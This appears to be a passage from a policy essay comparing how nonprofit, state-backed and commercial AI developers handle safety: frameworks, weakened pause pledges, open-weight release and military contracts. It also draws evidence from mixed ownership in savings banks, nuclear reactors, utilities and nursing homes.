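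Companies seldom publish such detailed tests of rivals' models, and this laboratory tested American and Chinese ones side by side. However, neither list of models includes any of the laboratory's own. Zou and colleagues also report no safety tests of Intern-S1-Pro, although they found it much better than its rivals at some biological tasks, and biological risk is one of the framework's seven areas. The laboratory may have tested its models privately, but outsiders know less about how it assesses them than about how it assesses GPT-5.2.

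Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has moved away from the frontier. In 2023 it released a 180-billion-parameter Falcon model, then among the largest open models, but it has since focused on smaller, more efficient models and on Arabic. This work is useful to people the largest companies may serve poorly.

In Seoul in May 2024, the institute signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues later scored 12 frameworks, including one from G42, in the same emirate, but none from the institute. So even developers that share a government can differ in what they publish about safety.

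### Mistral as a national champion

Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in 2023. It sells models and services to businesses and governments. It also publishes the weights of many of its models, so customers can run them on their own computers without depending on an American supplier. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip manufacturing equipment.

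The "national champion" label fits Mistral's relationship with the French government fairly well. President Emmanuel Macron has publicly urged people to use Mistral's chatbot, and the French armed forces are a customer. But Mistral is legally an ordinary company that got most of its money from venture capital and other private investors, and the French state doesn't control its board.

The Future of Life Institute's index ranked Mistral last. The institute recommends that Mistral publish a full safety framework and governance structure, and says the company's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier AI. Mistral has published little about safety despite its state support. But the more careful American companies also had to please investors and customers, so Mistral's low score doesn't show whether state support made it less careful.

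### Does freedom from revenue help safety research?

Supporters of nonprofit and public developers argue that researchers who don't have to earn revenue can work more slowly and openly. LawZero, for example, has spent much of its first year or so on a theory that may never lead to a product. Ai2 and EleutherAI publish training records that most companies would treat as trade secrets.

But researchers can use this freedom for many things besides safety. None of the nine most recent items on Ai2's news page, from August to November 2026, is mainly about preventing harm from AI. They cover subjects such as climate models, satellite images, robot learning and cancer research. Ai2 has done safety work before, including an open tool that detects harmful requests and responses, but safety is only a small part of its mission. Companies can also be open, as IBM showed by coming first in the transparency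 index.

Donors and governments also have their own aims. The NSF described its award to Ai2 partly as a way to strengthen American competitiveness, and Ai2 said the project would "help ensure America's leadership in AI". LawZero chose to be a nonprofit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures", yet it will now depend heavily on two governments. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised LawZero for strengthening the country's sovereign AI capacity.

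The Allen foundation redirected Ai2 by changing what it would pay for, and Canada or Germany could do the same to LawZero, though the evidence above doesn't show that a government has interfered with LawZero's research. A nonprofit with several unrelated funders would be safer from this pressure than one with a single generous backer.

### Testing from behind the frontier

Critics point out that developers far behind the frontier can't test what matters most, because some dangerous abilities appear only in the most capable models. Hacking is a good example. In February 2026 Liu and colleagues reported that AI agents could solve easy and moderately difficult hacking challenges but consistently failed those that needed long plans or complex analysis of unfamiliar software. In April Anthropic announced it was restricting its Mythos model. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos had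 found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and could write working attacks without human guidance.

The Shanghai researchers had no obvious way to anticipate this, since they could test only models that companies had already released. Their assessment of the danger was out of date within about two months. To avoid this problem, a public or nonprofit laboratory needs either early access to companies' models or a frontier model of its own. Early access is far cheaper, but companies can refuse it.

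Some useful safety research doesn't require a frontier model. EleutherAI could test data filtering on small models, and Bengio could write his proof without training a model at all. It is harder to find out whether the results hold for much larger systems. For example, a frontier model might infer some of the dangerous knowledge that its developer removed from its training data. Companies will probably have to run that test, so the value of this research depends partly on whether they take it up.

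### Releases that nobody can undo

A second criticism concerns open release, which most of these developers favour. Concordia AI and the Chinese company Z.ai discuss it in detail in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the Shanghai framework. They point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back. After release, the developer can't see who is using the model, and a correction works only if users choose to install it. Users can also remove the safeguards on purpose, or weaken them by accident when they train the model further on harmless data.

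The Apertus team has faced a mild version of this problem. If somebody asks it to remove their personal data, it can't recall copies of the model that people have already downloaded. It offers a filter for the model's answers and advises users to download a new version every six months. That may be enough to protect a private address, because a careful user has no reason to avoid the filter, but somebody who wanted to build a weapon would leave it out.

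The Shanghai framework is also poorly suited to the laboratory that helped write it. Tse and colleagues explain that many of its procedures assume the developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model. Shanghai AI Laboratory can't do any of these things after it releases its Intern models openly. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers of open models to set stricter limits before release.

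The two criticisms partly offset each other. A developer too far behind to study the most dangerous abilities usually can't release models that have them either, so Apertus and Pythia probably add little risk. The risk from open release grows as a developer catches up. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported in August that its risk measures had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. In September it reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model.

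Running or modifying the largest open models also takes considerable money and skill. Tse and colleagues conclude that well-resourced groups pose the main risk of misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but such groups may also be the most able to do serious damage.

Mistral and the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index also publish open weights, so irreversible release is not limited to nonprofits and states. LawZero, a nonprofit, could instead offer its system as a service and keep control of it. Release policy is therefore a separate choice from institutional form, though nonprofit and public developers tend to choose openness because it serves their missions.

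### Do governments go easy on their own developers?

A government that owns or promotes a developer may hesitate to regulate it, and France offers some direct evidence. In November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI law, the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Mistral had lobbied for lighter treatment, and one of its advisers and early shareholders was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The Union adopted binding rules anyway, though with lighter duties for many open models. The French government's interest in Mistral affected its position, but France, as one of 27 member states, could not decide alone.

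China has no such higher authority, and the regulator and the laboratories have close ties. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the country's internet regulator guided work on a national AI safety framework, to which leading research laboratories contributed. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, then praised the framework on the regulator's website as a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025). These ties could make the regulator lenient or give officials technical knowledge they would otherwise lack.

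Some signs suggest that Chinese regulation has had an effect. The Future of Life Institute says that the ratings of the three Chinese companies in its index largely reflect their regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership. It also criticises the companies for leaving the most extreme risks to the government. *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that the regulator had drawn attention to the danger of losing control of AI. But this is much easier than delaying a model that the government wants, and no Chinese example of such a delay is publicly known. Publicly owned utilities offer a better test because their compliance records are far longer.

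### Public control of private releases

Governments can also control developers they don't own. Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Within days, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension under export-control powers, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. By November, Anthropic was again selling a Fable model to the general public, the successor Fable 5.2.

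These restrictions make it harder to divide developers into public and private. The American government has already shown that it can stop a private company's release without owning any of its shares or running frontier AI as a single government-led project, as some people want. It could do so partly because the company, Anthropic, controls the computers its models run on. The Swiss government pays for Apertus but could not withdraw it, because anyone can keep a copy.

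Governments also fund private AI developers, and companies fund nonprofit ones. In December 2024 Canada announced C$240 million for Cohere, a private AI company, to expand its computing power, according to the Government of Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024). That is not far below the most that Canada and Germany together have promised LawZero. Nvidia, a listed company, pays about half the cost of Ai2's public science project.

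Public control doesn't always lead to tighter limits than private control, either. Before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

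## Do developers copy one another's safety practices?

AI developers have readily copied one another's safety documents, but they have been much slower to copy practices that would delay them or reduce their control. Safety frameworks are the easiest practice to trace because developers publish dated versions and sometimes credit the source of an idea.

### How the safety framework spread

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, with first proposing "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic became the first developer to publish one, on 19 September 2023. Its policy consisted mainly of commitments to have stricter safeguards in place if a model gained certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level and described in detail only the levels it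 expected to need soon.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework 90 days after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic (2026) says that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months", though Google DeepMind took eight months. Williams and Freund count a total of 11 companies that have followed Anthropic, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

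| Date | Step | What was already there | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | METR's proposal | Named levels of safeguards and a pledge to pause |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards | A separate rating for each kind of risk |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Capability thresholds | Its own "critical capability levels" |
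| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | The published framework | A joint promise by 16 companies, with a deadline |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's second version | Ideas from Anthropic and Meta | A detailed clause about competitors |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | The published framework | A route to complying with binding law |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | The published framework | A legal duty for large developers |

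The best evidence of copying is in two footnotes to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In October 2024 Anthropic began to require Capability Reports, on what a model can do, and Safeguards Reports, on how well its protections work. Six months later OpenAI's framework introduced reports with almost the same names, and OpenAI notes in one footnote that this "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". In the other, it says that Meta's framework helped it choose its criteria for which risks to track. OpenAI, then controlled by a charity, had therefore borrowed from a trust-controlled company and an ordinary listed one, which is modest but direct evidence that developers with different institutional forms learn from one another.

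Copying the format didn't guarantee that the rules were strict. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, graded the framework's clauses by strength, from permissions to requirements. They found that it calls for systematic testing in only three of 24 categories in a catalogue of AI risks, and strictly requires it in none. Their standard is harsh, since a chief executive can disregard any voluntary document. But they are right that OpenAI's leaders appoint their own safety advisers and can overrule them.

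### Imitation, shared staff or government pressure?

The footnotes show that some developers imitated others. Shared staff probably also made their policies more alike. Anthropic's founders, including the engineer Ben Mann (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026, *Pathways to AGI*), came from OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite of Anthropic's policy, once sat on OpenAI's board. People who had worked together might well have written similar policies without copying each other's documents.

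Neither explanation fits the dates of the later frameworks well. In Seoul, the companies promised to publish frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs that month, xAI's as a draft. If each had been copying Anthropic at its own pace, we would expect the dates to be more spread out. Governments may also have influenced the earliest frameworks, since Britain had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023.

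Mistral and Z.ai also signed the public promise in Seoul, but two years later the Future of Life Institute was still urging both to publish a full framework.

The law then changed what the frameworks cover, as well as making publication compulsory. In OpenAI's voluntary framework, severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to comply with the law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from its voluntary framework in 2025. OpenAI admits that its methods for assessing manipulation are at an early stage.

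The legal version is stricter on these points but omits the promise to halt development. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for legal compliance, so both companies can loosen their voluntary policies without necessarily breaking the law.

The framework is still the clearest case of a spillover effect in AI. METR, a nonprofit, proposed it, Anthropic, a mission-bound company, tried it first, competitors adopted versions of it, and legislators made it a legal requirement. It is harder to say how much this depended on Anthropic's institutional form. METR might have persuaded another cautious developer to go first, and governments might have asked for something similar anyway.

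### The "race to the top"

Anthropic planned for this kind of imitation. It calls this a "race to the top", in which competition pushes developers to strengthen their safeguards. It hoped other companies would adopt policies like its own, which might then become industry standards or inform laws.

Anthropic also hoped that the policy would lead its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and that governments would be helping to coordinate the most expensive safeguards by the time they were necessary. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that the policy had changed its own behaviour and encouraged others to imitate it, but that it had produced little agreement about the risks and that governments had moved slowly.

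A simple model helps to explain why some practices spread and others don't. Suppose a developer's gain from adopting a practice is

net gain = r − d − k(1 − s)

Here r is the benefit in reputation, recruitment or goodwill from regulators, d is the direct cost, s is the share of rivals that do the same, and k is what the developer loses by falling behind if no rival does. The values that follow are invented. Publishing a framework might have r = 2, d = 1 and k = 0, because rivals gain no ground while a developer writes a document. The net gain is then 1, whatever rivals do. A long pause in training might have the same r and d but k = 10. The net gain is still 1 if every rival pauses, but −9 if none does, and the developer needs 90% of them to pause to break even.

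In this model, a mission-bound company might care more about r or less about k than other companies do. It would then adopt some practices that they reject, but a large enough k would outweigh the difference.

Some safety practices have spread even though they cost money to run. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological weapons, including filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers. It says the cost was reasonable and that some other companies have since introduced similar filters. OpenAI's newer monitoring will be a harder test of whether competitors copy such practices. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts its computing overhead at about 20%, enough to noticeably affect a competitor's budget.

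Anthropic now promises in its policy to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own, and if it could match it at a similar cost. It won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. Williams and Freund would like other companies to make the same promise. Such promises would spread cheap improvements but few expensive ones.

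### Weaker pledges to pause

A pledge to pause was the most demanding part of the early frameworks. Anthropic's original policy, quoted in PC Gamer, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless adequate protections were in place.

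Williams and Freund trace the pledge's exception to the first version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Many people nonetheless thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them.

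In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned the company's most ambitious safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and said "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The main argument was that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

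It gave three further reasons:

- Tests rarely showed clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little ground at the federal level.
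- A single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a very expensive safeguard or a pause.

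These are good reasons to rewrite the thresholds but weaker reasons to drop the pause, which would have protected the public in exactly those cases where a necessary safeguard was impossible. The argument about careless rivals also depends on the world being safer with Anthropic among the leading developers. That may be true, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still promises delays in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we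 have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will also delay to match their safety.

This leaves out the most worrying situation, in which several rivals are close behind and at least one is careless. The second promise doesn't apply if even one rival fails to convince Anthropic. If each of four rivals independently had an 80% chance of convincing Anthropic, all four would do so only about 41% of the time. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to. Anthropic (2026) explains that an edit in April made its freedom to pause in those cases clearer, after readers had asked about it.

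OpenAI's clause about competitors, from April 2025, is narrower. OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm what has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI could meet that last condition by being only slightly more protective than a very careless rival, so the clause's protection depends largely on how honestly OpenAI assesses the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

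The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers thought such changes by the four companies had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

### Why four different developers moved the same way

These four developers have different institutional forms. Anthropic has its trust, OpenAI is under a charity, Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. If any of these arrangements strongly protected a costly safety pledge, we would expect at least one company to have kept its pledge intact. So for this practice, institutional form seems to have little direct effect compared with competitive pressure.

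Z.ai's record looks cleaner in this comparison only because it never published a framework that it could weaken. The four companies also may not have changed to the same degree. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had doubted Anthropic would really pause. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra transparency.

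It is unclear whether the companies were copying each other's retreat. OpenAI published its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's version 3, so it can't have copied that. But Anthropic had broadened its own exception six months before OpenAI's clause. OpenAI may have borrowed the idea, or both companies may have been responding to the same competitors.

Some of the same developers have since called for a joint pause. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, as had Google DeepMind's chief executive. Every proposal depended on several well-funded companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at once under verifiable terms, and no company offered to go first. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an article on ai-today.org, describes a later OpenAI plan for common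 limits on AI capability. That plan also leaves the exact threshold undecided.

A developer with a weak pledge can still pause. OpenAI paused in August and September 2026 without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that Astra might be at the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which the framework called for OpenAI to "halt further development". The written rule may therefore have helped, although the Hugging Face break-in would have given managers a reason to stop anyway.

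### The Pentagon dispute

A developer that turns down dangerous work prevents harm only if nobody else does it on the same terms. One test came in early 2026, when Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Other developers quickly took the work. xAI had already agreed to let the military use its models in classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work in late February, within hours of the breakdown with Anthropic. It too accepted all lawful uses, but said its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI relied on existing law, its own technical safeguards and the involvement of its staff to enforce these limits. Anthropic had wanted explicit limits that didn't depend on what the law allowed.

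Anthropic's refusal therefore didn't keep advanced AI out of classified military work. It may have affected the terms, because OpenAI named almost the same limits Anthropic had lost its contract over. But we don't know what OpenAI would have asked for if Anthropic had given in, and outsiders can't check how the limits work in classified settings.

The refusal didn't clearly end military use of Claude either. The Future of Life Institute mentions a reported link between Anthropic's technology and the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which reportedly killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, and that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic's limits therefore ruled out much less than its public stand might suggest.

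Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses. Anthropic took part in this shift before the dispute, in which it refused to go further.

OpenAI and xAI accepted the work, which fits Eldar and Ørberg's argument in Bloomberg Government that a company's structure affects which contracts it will take. But no other leading developer followed Anthropic's example. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Rivals could see that they might lose more than one contract if they refused.

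### Structures that nobody copied

No other leading developer has created a trust like Anthropic's. OpenAI's cap on investors' profits didn't spread either, and OpenAI removed it in 2025. Eldar and Ørberg explain that the cap reflected an expectation that OpenAI would reinvest its profits, whereas it can now pay them out.

The public benefit corporation has been more popular than a trust. xAI and OpenAI both adopted it after Anthropic did. It is much easier to copy because shareholders keep their votes.

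The difference depends partly on who has to agree. A safety team can draft a framework and a chief executive can approve it, but creating a trust with real power requires founders or shareholders to give up some control over the board. That is easiest when a company is young, and much harder at Meta or Alphabet, where the founders would have to give up power they have held for years.

Anthropic also wrote its risk policy for others to use, and said that such policies should be "exportable". It published the policy in full from the start but kept the trust's governing agreement private for years. The trust is still not known to have stopped a dangerous decision, so other companies have little evidence that copying it would make their models safer.

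Some of Anthropic's newer practices depend on its structure. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Meta or xAI could commission outside reviews now, but neither has a comparable independent body to approve the reviewers. Without one, the managers responsible for a model would probably choose its reviewers.

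## What have other industries with mixed ownership shown?

Hospitals, nursing homes, savings banks and utilities have had mixed ownership for decades, and researchers have compared thousands of them. No kind of owner was safest in every industry. Savings institutions took more risks when shareholders owned them than when customers did. But publicly owned utilities broke environmental rules more often than private ones, and American nuclear reactors seem to have been at least as safe after their owners began selling power at market prices.

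Research on savings institutions, reactors and utilities is about direct effects, while research on nursing homes and hospitals is mostly about spillovers, which can raise or lower standards depending on who dominates the local market.

### Thrifts and building societies

American savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, take deposits and lend mainly to home buyers. Some are mutuals, owned by their depositors, and others are stock companies, owned by shareholders. Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, expected stock thrifts to take more risk than mutuals because their depositors are owed a fixed sum, while a separate group, the shareholders, gets whatever is left.

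Suppose a thrift has $100 million in assets and owes its depositors $95 million. Safe loans would earn it $2 million. Risky loans have an even chance of gaining or losing $12 million, so on average they earn nothing. Safe loans leave the shareholders with $7 million after depositors are paid. Risky loans leave them with either $17 million or nothing, an average of $8.5 million. The shareholders do better on average with risky loans, even though the thrift earns less, because someone else has to cover the $7 million shortfall if the loans lose money. A mutual thrift has no separate shareholders to collect the gains.

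Esty compared stock and mutual thrifts between 1982 and 1988 and found that profits varied more at stock thrifts. When mutuals converted to stock ownership, they invested more in risky assets and their profits became more variable. The evidence on conversions is more convincing because it comes from the same institutions over time, which accounts for lasting differences between them. But managers may have converted because they already wanted to expand into riskier business.

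In a companion paper, *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997), Esty followed two thrifts that had been similar before 1983. One stayed mutual, while the other converted to stock ownership and only then adopted a riskier strategy. The converted thrift eventually failed, but made large payments to its controlling shareholders before it did. Two thrifts can't establish a general rule, but these behaved as the theory predicts.

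Katerina Simons, in the *New England Economic Review*, studied 468 savings institutions (thrifts) that existed in New England in 1983. By the time of her study, 28 had failed. The failure rate was 4% among mutuals and 11% among stock thrifts. If ownership made no difference and each thrift failed independently, there would be less than a 1% chance of stock thrifts making up so many of the failures. But the failures weren't independent, since a fall in local property prices hurt many lenders at once. Simons found that thrifts that had converted from mutual to stock ownership quickly lent out the money they raised by selling shares, and that their loans were riskier than the mutuals' but no more profitable.

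Britain had a similar experience with building societies, which are mutual mortgage lenders. Several of the largest became banks in the 1990s. According to Economics Help, an educational website, Northern Rock converted in 1997 and Bradford & Bingley in 2000, and the government took over both in the 2008 financial crisis. The Building Societies Association's *List of demutualised building societies* puts their combined debt to taxpayers at around £50 billion. Halifax, which also converted in 1997, became part of Lloyds Banking Group. The Independent observed that none of the converted societies survived the crisis as an independent company.

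Some of the converted societies disappeared without failing, though. Barclays, for example, bought the Woolwich years before the financial crisis. The Dunfermline Building Society stayed mutual and still collapsed in 2009. The societies that converted were also often large and ambitious, so those that stayed mutual are not a good comparison group. *From demutualisation to meltdown* (Klimecki and Willmott, 2009) links the failures of Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley to the business models they adopted after conversion, but also to the wider deregulation of finance, which affected every lender.

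Competition didn't force most of these conversions. *Building Societies Demutualisation in the UK* (Stephens, 2001) examines each society that had converted and rejects the idea that mutual ownership had become obsolete. Changes in the industry required conversion only where a larger company took over a small mutual. In the other cases managers had a choice, and some converted because they thought it would help them stay independent.

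### Nuclear reactors that changed hands

The American nuclear industry is a good counterexample to the idea, which one might take from the thrifts, that the pursuit of profit is dangerous wherever outsiders bear part of the loss. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power companies, as Davis and Wolfram describe in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*. Regulators had set the utilities' prices, but the new owners sold at market prices. Some policymakers worried that these companies would neglect safety to save money.

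*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) tested this with a difference-in-differences design that compared the sold reactors with those that price-regulated utilities kept. Safety improved at the sold reactors. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman reports fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, less radiation exposure for workers and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. Output also rose by 10 percentage points, which one might expect to create more opportunities for accidents.

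Hausman thinks the new owners had a stronger reason to prevent breakdowns. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so an operator that sells power at market prices loses a lot of profit whenever a safety problem shuts the reactor down. A utility that can recover its costs through regulated prices loses less. On this view, better maintenance improved both output and safety.

The improvement may have been smaller than Hausman estimated. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study initiating events. Their corrected estimate of the effect was much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) published a reply. Hausman's estimates were also imprecise because unsafe events are rare. Both analyses are still evidence against the fear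 that the sales would make reactors noticeably less safe.

The reactor sales provide less evidence about nonprofit ownership, because most of the utilities that sold reactors already belonged to shareholders. The sales changed how operators earned their profits rather than introducing a profit motive. They also put more reactors under the same management. Davis and Wolfram found that the three largest companies came to control more than a third of American nuclear capacity, so some of the gains may have come from experienced operators running more plants.

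Hausman adds three warnings. The chance of a catastrophe can't be measured directly, and smaller incidents are only presumed to rise and fall with it. The financial incentive depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an operator might keep earning money from a faulty reactor. An owner who expects to close a plant soon would have less reason to pay for repairs.

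Other evidence suggests that the regulator matters. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a preprint, reports that American reactors that were reviewed for longer before receiving an operating licence later had fewer reportable safety events. If regulators had only taken longer over the worst designs, one would expect the opposite. But a long review could also reflect a cautious operator or an active state government, so the result doesn't prove that the scrutiny made the reactors safer.

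### Public utilities and environmental rules

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) tests whether public ownership, which removes shareholders, is safer than private ownership, using two American environmental laws that apply equally to both. The study covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

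The table shows how public operators compared with similar private ones, after adjustments for features such as size, state, year and local income.

| Law | Kind of breach | Difference at public operators |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Any non-compliance during the year | 9% more likely |
| Clean Air Act | "High-priority" violation, usually of pollution limits | 20% more likely |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | Health violation, such as too much of a contaminant | 14% more violations |
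| Safe Drinking Water Act | Failure to test the water or report results properly | 29% more violations |

These differences are smaller in absolute terms. About 11% of the plants and hospitals broke an air pollution rule in an average year, and public ownership added about one percentage point. The largest difference was in testing and reporting. Konisky and Teodoro consider this the better sign of how ownership affects management, since a utility can exceed a contaminant limit just because its river is dirtier.

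They explain the gap by arguing that public bodies find the rules harder to follow and have less to fear from breaking them. A private company can often pass the expense of new equipment on to customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. Penalties also deter public bodies less, because a fine falls on the same public that the regulator is meant to protect, and closing the only local water supplier is rarely realistic. Public bodies have political allies too. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of rulings over its Tellico Dam but eventually won an exemption from Congress.

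The evidence that regulators go easier on public operators is weaker than the evidence on violations. Public plants and hospitals that broke the Clean Air Act were about 20% less likely to be fined than private ones. They were only 1% less likely to be punished at all, and public water utilities were 3% less likely to face formal action. Neither of these smaller differences was statistically significant.

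The results on violations also have limits. When Konisky and Teodoro widened their air pollution analysis to every kind of large facility, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant. They think this is because the facilities varied too much. An earlier study of water systems, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that its detailed results broadly agree with theirs. Public operators may also take on harder cases that no company wants. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky said privatisation is "not the only solution" and suggested giving public agencies more help and stronger incentives.

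### Nonprofit nursing homes and their competitors

Comparing nonprofit and for-profit organizations directly can miss much of the effect of ownership. Grabowski and Hirth (2003) pointed out that most studies of nursing homes made only this comparison and ignored how many homes of each type were nearby. They asked whether a larger nonprofit share of the market improved the for-profit homes.

As the nonprofit share of a nursing home market rose, quality improved at for-profit homes and in the market overall. Families find it hard to judge a home's care, and Grabowski and Hirth think many treat nonprofit status as a sign of quality. Where families can easily choose a nonprofit, a bad for-profit home has more trouble filling its beds and must improve or close.

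Invented numbers can show how large this effect might be compared with the direct one. Suppose nonprofit homes score 80 out of 100 for quality. For-profit homes score 60 where they have no nonprofit competitors, and gain half a point for each percentage point of nonprofit share, up to a score of 80. If nonprofits grow from nothing to 20% of the market, the for-profit homes rise to 70 and the average becomes

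0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 70 = 72

Replacing a fifth of the homes with better ones accounts for 4 points of the 12-point gain, and improvement in the rest accounts for the other 8. When 40% of the homes are nonprofit, all the homes score 80. A researcher who compared the nonprofits with the other homes in that market would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the nonprofits contributed nothing.

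Grabowski and Hirth also had to account for the possibility that nonprofits are more common where care would be better anyway. They used instrumental variables, a method in which researchers find a factor that affects the nonprofit share but has no other influence on quality, then use only the variation in nonprofit share that the factor explains. The results are reliable only if the factor has no other influence on quality, which nobody can fully test.

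For-profit nursing facilities can also influence nonprofit ones. Bowblis, Brunt and Grabowski (2016) studied how nursing facilities classify patients when they bill Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Nonprofits put fewer patients in the most expensive categories. But as for-profit companies came to dominate a market, both kinds of facility billed for more patients at the highest rates.

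### Nonprofit hospitals in commercial markets

Horwitz and Nichols (2009), in *Hospital ownership and medical services*, found the same kind of commercial influence among American hospitals. The longer working paper, *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (2007), uses about 46,000 yearly records from general hospitals outside rural areas, covering 1988 to 2005. Horwitz and Nichols recorded which of 45 medical services each hospital offered and sorted the services by profitability. They then compared hospitals in markets where for-profits had more than 15% of the business with those in markets where for-profits had less than 10%.

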